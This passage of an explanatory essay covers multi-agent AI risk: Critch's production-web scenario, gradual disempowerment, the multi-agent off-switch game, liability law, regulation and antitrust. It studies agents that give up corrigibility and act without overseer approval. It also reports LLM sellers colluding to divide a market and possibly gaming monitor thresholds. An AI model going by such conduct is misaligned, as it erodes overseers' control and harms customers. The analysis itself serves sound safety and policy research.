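Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies, and countries with loose rules attract the companies. The ending is the same each time, because the pressure to produce more drives every step, whoever takes it. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, says that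 this kind of process is easier to explain by the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, than by what particular firms do.

If Critch is right, correcting or shutting down one company achieves little because another takes its place. He recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making each system care about human survival. A reviewer of his post admired it but doubted that companies always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to what the companies do.

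### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of argument from the economy to governments and culture. They think institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a practical reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence this way without a sudden advance in AI or any hostile system.

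Governments also pay pensions to people who have stopped working, because pensioners vote and others care about them. For the argument to hold, votes and sympathy would have to lose force as well, which is harder to establish than the loss of jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. People who are losing their income might well act to stop that advance.

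Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use a fable to argue that competition can erode restraint. A hundred fishing boats leave harbour and hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with a catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Fines, reputation and law encourage some restraint among people, but Bariach and Law think AI agents will soon interact without such support.

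The ten boats in the fable could stand for agents that ignore their owners' wishes, or for agents serving owners who don't mind harming whales. Better alignment would help only in the first case, so the fable doesn't settle whether alignment is enough. Bariach and Law expect both kinds of agent. They still consider it essential to train each agent well, but want as much investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents deal with one another.

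### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave a mathematical reason why an agent might want this. Suppose an agent thinks an advertising campaign is equally likely to gain £60,000 or lose £40,000. If it launches the campaign without asking, it expects to gain £10,000. If it first asks a manager who knows which will happen, the campaign runs only when it is profitable. The expected gain is then £30,000, so the agent waits for the manager's decision.

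Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that this willingness can disappear when there are two agents. Their manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly, especially when the options are close. If an agent's estimate of a campaign's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

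where β measures how error-prone the manager is. An unsure agent has more to gain from asking, but a manager who makes more mistakes is less worth asking.

In the main example, separate agents control a firm's two campaigns. Both σ and β are 1, so an agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other agent's to lose 0.48. If only one campaign is possible, its agent waits, because 0.48 is below 0.5.

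If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what the campaigns would earn alone. Suppose that agent 2 launches. By launching as well, agent 1 changes the firm's result by

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

Agent 1's expected change is 0.4 × 0.96, or 0.384. The variance is 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16. The expected change exceeds that limit, so agent 1 launches without asking. For agent 2, the expected change is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36, so it launches too.

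The table shows what agent 1 and then agent 2 expect the firm to earn:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 drops its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 drops its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents launching is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither chooses at random, although both expect a better result if both wait. If one agent waits, the manager could run the other campaign alone, which the waiting agent believes would lose money.

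This failure depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the best available option, waiting would never do worse than launching. The failure also depends on how the campaigns' values combine. If they simply add up, any number of agents that each accept correction alone will also accept it together. But a small departure from simple addition is enough to change that. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects 0.55 and stops waiting.

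The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs without revising their own. It has a single overseer, so it doesn't directly cover agents with different owners. Agrawal and colleagues leave that case to future work and expect it to be harder. The theorem shows that agents can lose corrigibility when they interact, but not how often real agents would.

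An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two owners, though only as an illustration. Two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for their governments, each nation scores 6. If both act, each scores 3. If only one acts, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. Acting is safer for a nation that distrusts the other, but waiting has the higher expected score if the nation thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one third. Here, a credible message between the two governments could be enough to prevent the bad outcome.

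### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point about Critch's story in the comments on the post. Shareholders need air and water too, so a company that lets these run out is failing its owners. In Christiano's view, the production web is therefore a story about misaligned systems. An aligned company could automate and trade just as hard and still hand the proceeds to its shareholders. Its automated chief executive would warn the board of the danger and seek a deal with other companies, whose owners would otherwise die too.

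He also thinks that owners who care about people would lose ground to their competitors very slowly. If most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%, he estimates that this owner's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of an owner's wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his point, and the owner still becomes almost 7,000 times richer.

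Critch answered that the warnings might come but make no difference. In his scenario, a board that insists on regular meetings with its automated chief executive finds that the company is becoming slower than its rivals, so it tells the system to go ahead without asking. It does this even after the system warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all of them to slow down, but no single board can arrange that.

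Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each of 10,000 successive steps preserves 99.99% of what an owner wants, only 37% is left. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. Christiano replied that a system is a textbook case of misalignment if it keeps its owner content while drifting away from what the owner really wants, so better alignment is still the remedy.

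Two other participants supported Christiano, with reservations. Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the systems in the story were misaligned, but accepted that systems aligned with different users could still ruin a shared resource. Carl Shulman argued that governments would intervene. By his figures, the United States, its allies and China made up about 40% of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. With honest AI advisers, their leaders would foresee the danger, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Shulman added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

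Christiano's reply is strong against the extinction story, because the owners die along with everyone else. It is much weaker against most of the cases described earlier, because the harm fell on outsiders. For example, a perfectly aligned pricing program can serve the shop that owns it while customers pay more. A company that maximises the value of its shares does not fully protect even its shareholders, since, as another participant pointed out, a person can own shares in a factory that poisons their local water.

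### Markets, courts and regulators

The view that existing institutions can deal with such harm has a long history. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, the parties to an externality can settle it between themselves. AI agents might bring the real world closer to these conditions by lowering the cost of negotiation. Where bargaining fails, governments can tax, ban or regulate. After the Flash Crash, for example, American regulators introduced price limits, which didn't require anyone to align the trading programs.

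In Critch's story, regulators fail because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying cheap goods. The same laws can stop rival boards from agreeing to slow down. But Critch doesn't think regulation is hopeless, and he endorses a proposal for regulators that compete with one another to keep up with the technology.

Regulators acted within months of the Flash Crash, which caused sudden and public damage. They have done much less about high prices that separate programs learn to charge without an agreement. Existing institutions therefore seem more reliable at dealing with harm that people can see and trace to a cause than with slow losses spread over many people.

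### Where the two sides part

Christiano's argument depends on owners learning about a danger while they can still act. Researchers could test this by giving agents a simulated business whose success slowly damages something the owner values, and counting how many agents warn the owner before the damage is permanent. They would also have to observe how owners respond, because in Critch's story the board carries on after being warned. If most owners stopped when warned, Critch's story would be much less convincing. OpenAI missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that having the information isn't always enough.

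The two sides also disagree about whether owners could make agreements that hold. The truces between copies of one Anthropic model are encouraging, but a harder test would use agents from rival companies whose owners could each gain by breaking the deal, and compare results with and without a penalty for breaking it. If deals held only with the penalty, safety would depend on the enforcer as well as the agents. Outsiders also need protection from agreements that do hold, because agents that can commit their owners to a slower pace could also commit them to higher prices.

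Finally, they differ on how much time competition leaves. Critch estimated in 2021 that there was at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race in which two or more cultures gave up control of their technology, but he had no measurements to support the figure. Comparing the growth of similar companies that do and don't require a person to approve their AI systems' decisions would give better evidence. If the companies without approval grew 2% faster each year, a competitor that required it would take 35 years to fall to half their size, which leaves time for new laws and treaties. If they grew 20% faster, it would take less than four years, about as long as American tenants waited from their first lawsuits over rent software to the final approval of their settlements.

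## Responsibility and rules when no single party caused the harm

Courts already face the question of who pays when several AI systems cause harm together, even though each did what its maker and owner intended. New laws would have to settle it. Rules on testing, reporting and competition raise similar problems because most of them deal with one company at a time.

### Who pays when every system met its specification?

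In this invented example, two greenhouse companies collect rainwater in tanks beside the same stream. Both use the same supplier's program to empty their tanks before a storm. Each company stays within its legal limit for releasing water. One evening, the program opens both sets of tanks at the same time, and the stream floods a cottage, causing £120,000 of damage.

To win a negligence claim in English law, the cottage's owner has to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that people who use AI agents often can't foresee what the agents will do, which makes a breach hard to prove. The greenhouse companies could argue that they kept to their limits and knew nothing about each other's programs. If the court agrees, and finds that the supplier was careful too, she will get no compensation.

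The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under a senior judge, believes that existing law can deal with most harm from AI. Its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), doesn't bind courts but may persuade them. Normally, the owner must show that the flood would not have happened without a particular company's breach. She can show this if two greenhouses released water and either release alone would have been harmless. But if twenty did, the cottage might have flooded even if one of the companies had kept its tanks shut. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court couldn't hold each careless company liable for materially contributing to the damage. This would solve the causation problem, but each company would still be liable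 only if it had breached a duty.

The supplier may be easier to hold liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. But this supplier sells a program for a single purpose and may know that two customers share a stream.

The table compares four rules. It assumes that if all three companies were careless, a court would assign 30% of the blame to each greenhouse and 40% to the supplier.

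| Rule | Owner receives if nobody was careless | Owner receives if all were careless and the supplier is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each company pays its own share | £0 | £72,000 |
| Negligence with joint liability | £0 | £120,000 |
| Strict liability for the supplier alone | £120,000 | £0, unless the supplier has insurance |
| The owner's own flood insurance | £120,000 | £120,000 |

Under joint liability, the owner can claim the full amount from any careless company, which can then try to recover the others' shares. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, recommends this rule in American law when two or more careless deployers or users of generative AI together cause indivisible harm. Its results suggest that jurors would not find an innocent company at fault just to get the victim paid. But a solvent company may have to pay for a bankrupt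 one's mistakes. The study also acknowledges that the rule could slow AI deployment.

Strict liability applies even when no one was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that it suits AI systems that work like ordinary tools and cause harm through a defect. A program that meets its specification can still be defective if the specification was unsafe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use alongside the product. This might cover a second greenhouse, although the directive doesn't mention shared streams.

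The choice of rule also affects who prevents the next flood. Suppose the chance of a flood is 2% a year, so the expected damage is £2,400 a year. Either greenhouse could prevent the flood with a water gauge that costs £2,000 a year. If the two greenhouses split the damage equally, each expects to pay £1,200 a year and neither buys the gauge, even though it costs less than the total expected damage. The supplier could prevent the flood by staggering the releases for £500 a year, and would do so if it had to pay for the damage, which favours making the supplier liable. But if the greenhouses used programs from different suppliers, neither supplier could stagger both releases. Strict liability may also drive small suppliers out of the market and leave everyone dependent on a few large ones.

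Insurance gets money to the owner fastest, but a shared supplier can undermine it. An insurer covering 1,000 such cottages can expect about 20 claims a year if the floods are independent. A faulty update to the program could produce hundreds of claims in one night.

Most of the harm in the earlier cases was financial, which the law does less to compensate. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* explains that English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. Contracts can allocate losses in advance, but only among the parties who sign them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that outsiders have to rely on the general law, and that the taskforce did not fully resolve the case of several interacting agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that when many reasonable actions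 add up to harm, there may be no decisive contributor to sue.

### Who tests systems together?

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and some on the deployer, which uses it. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mention interaction in three places:

- Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems.
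- Article 15(4) requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. If it keeps learning, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
- Article 72(2) requires monitoring after the system is in use, which must analyse its interaction with other AI systems "where relevant".

Once these rules apply, a provider will have to consider other systems, but only as they relate to its own product. If twenty employers reject the same applicant, for example, no provider will have to count the rejections across its competitors' systems. Ordinary retail pricing programs are not on the high-risk list.

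Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, comes closest to covering the failures described earlier. It lists a model's tendency to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems as a source of risk for developers to consider, although each developer assesses its own model.

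American state laws on advanced AI focus on disasters. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated exceeds $1 billion a year, but it built up through millions of monthly payments. Even if an advanced model had set those rents, the extra rent would not count as a catastrophe under this law.

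Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating groups of agents as well as single ones. A regulator could, for example, run a sealed simulation to which competing companies submit their systems. The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups in total, and updating one system makes the test results out of date for the half a million groups that include it. Companies would also worry about revealing to competitors how their systems respond.

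A regulator would therefore have to choose which combinations to test. Agentology, a graphical language from the Fraunhofer study of systemic risks, could help. According to Help Net Security, its diagrams show how information moves between agents, people and their environment, and how feedback changes behaviour over time. A diagram of the greenhouses would show two programs that use the same forecast and release water into the same stream. But somebody would first have to know that both greenhouses use the program.

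### Who must be told after an incident?

Several rules require developers to report incidents to the authorities:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
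| California, SB 53 | Developer of an advanced model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of advanced models | The state | 72 hours |

Under the EU Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authorities. None of these rules expressly requires a developer to warn an outside organisation whose systems its agent has entered. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have required a report under California's law either, because the main categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic risk.

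The outside organisation often most needs to know, since it can repair the weakness. Developers might object that early reports are often wrong and that a public warning can attract other attackers before the repair is finished. Notifying the victim privately within a few days, and sending the authorities a fuller report later, would address both objections fairly well.

When an incident involves several companies, each may see only a small oddity in its own records, and, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, companies systematically keep what they learn from incidents to themselves. An authority that collected reports from all of them could spot the pattern, but it would need very good security because hackers would want to steal its records of weaknesses.

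### How can agents be identified and stopped?

An authority can investigate an agent only if it can find out whose agent it is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues propose shared technical systems that would identify agents, shape their dealings with one another and help to undo damage. An earlier paper by Chan and other colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposes records of what agents do. Together, these proposals could work like this when a customer's agent books a hotel:

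1. The agent presents an identifier linked to its owner, perhaps with a certificate from an auditor who has tested it.
2. The hotel's system checks the identifier with the body that issued it.
3. Both sides record the request, the price and the confirmation.
4. If the agent booked the wrong month, a rollback cancels the booking and returns the money.
5. If the agent keeps making false bookings, the issuer withdraws its identifier, and other hotels can refuse to deal with it.

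Many of the measures needed are familiar; hotels, for example, already cancel bookings and refund cards. Such measures are harder to apply among millions of parties that don't know one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that nobody has the standing to issue and withdraw identifiers for all agents, and that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared systems.

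In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents, whose subjects include identity and security. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, so they help honest companies recognise one another but don't stop an agent that hides its identity.

Each part of the system has drawbacks. Activity records could reveal everything a person buys, so owners might reasonably want an issuer that discloses their names only under a court order. Whoever issues identifiers could exclude small developers or favour its own agents. Rollbacks can harm bystanders. If the hotel turned away another guest before the cancellation, refunding the first customer doesn't get that guest a room.

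Identification also doesn't settle who is responsible for joint harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where an agent might pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others. The records may then show which agent acted, even though its reason for acting can't be traced to any one person's choices. In the example of the navigation companies and the two roads, perfect records would only confirm that everyone had behaved as expected.

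### Do penalties work better than instructions?

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested whether published rules with automatic penalties would stop language models from dividing a market among themselves.

The experiment is based on a simulated market from earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which two sellers each choose how much of two products to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price. Each seller can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product differs between them. The sellers can't talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits.

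The following figures apply the earlier study's demand formula to three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Units of its cheaper product per seller | Units of the other product per seller | Price | Profit per seller per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Each seller makes only its cheaper product | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| A typical result in the earlier study | 80 | 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 |

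Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the sellers had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion, market division and holding back production, and warned that somebody might monitor them. In the third, a separate program checked the market after each round against fixed thresholds for signs such as concentrated market shares and specialisation.

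That program started with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a seller for a few rounds. Sellers could earn relief by spreading their production more evenly again. The rules were public, and each seller saw its own status and its rival's.

A fine deters a seller if the chance of receiving it, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the extra profit from breaking the rule. Dividing the market brings each seller an extra $356 a round in the table above. If the program detects the division half the time, the fine has to be at least $711. The lowest rate, 35% of $1,800, gives a fine of $630, which is too small, but the next rate gives $1,350, which is large enough.

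The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in matching pairs and in mixed ones, and ran each condition 90 times. They scored market division from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe division | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe division | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
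| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. A company therefore can't assume that telling its agent to compete fairly will be enough.

The penalties worked more by correcting the sellers' behaviour than by deterring it. The program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in all. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round, after the sellers had begun to divide the market.

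It is less clear that customers benefited. The score measures which seller makes which product, and the main results don't include prices. The typical result from the earlier study would count as severe division, yet its price is below the Nash equilibrium price because the sellers produce so much. Lower profits don't show that customers benefited either, because the fines were deducted from profits.

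The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Sellers under the third condition received regular advice to diversify, and diversifying lowers the score. A group that received the same notices without fines would show how much the fines contributed. Sellers that learn the thresholds could also stay just below them while keeping prices high, an example of Goodhart's law. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and that a market with two sellers is a narrow test.

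They also chose the size of the fines after trying several versions in this same market, and their program had data on every unit each seller made. A real authority would have to obtain such data from companies, keep it confidential and collect fines from sellers abroad.

### May rivals agree on safety measures?

Companies could also write common rules themselves, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the difficulty under the Sherman Act. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm, but they automatically treat a few kinds as illegal, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause in AI development could look like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would agree not to develop or release products for a time.

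A safety justification may not protect an agreement between competitors from US antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more willing to accept such an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers can't assume they will.

The risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause:

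| Arrangement | Legal risk, according to Felstead | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test can also stop its rivals' work |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High | The promises, checks and penalties that make it work are also evidence of an agreement |

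The shared auditor resembles the common supplier of rent software, and it might not protect the companies. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports the Department of Justice's view that competitors may be acting together if they share information and expect the same in return, even when a third party passes it on. That reasoning could apply to an auditor that tells each company how its rivals' tests went, though the department wasn't discussing AI safety.

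AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have been sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern.

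Woodward also cited the official 2014 policy on cybersecurity, under which companies can generally share technical information about threats without breaking competition law. By analogy, developers could probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw or an escaped agent. The policy offers much less support for agreements on release dates or the pace of research.

There is currently little official guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 (DOJ, 2026). New guidelines could reassure companies, but they wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI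 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the public replies to Dario Amodei's 12 September essay. Those replies committed the companies to so little that an agreement may be hard to prove.

European law may be stricter about informal cooperation. The European Commission can act against coordinated conduct or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). A safety arrangement among international companies would have to satisfy both systems.

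Under American competition law, two developers that openly agree to delay a dangerous model may face a lawsuit, even though it is generally legal for two pricing programs to learn separately to keep prices high. But a general exemption for safety agreements would be easy to abuse, because companies could present almost any delay as a precaution.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop when its model passes a defined danger threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would not bind developers abroad. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* also reports that the French developer Mistral already accuses some established companies of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". Lawmakers could reduce the risk of favouring established companies by basing the threshold on what a model can do and paying for small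 developers' tests.
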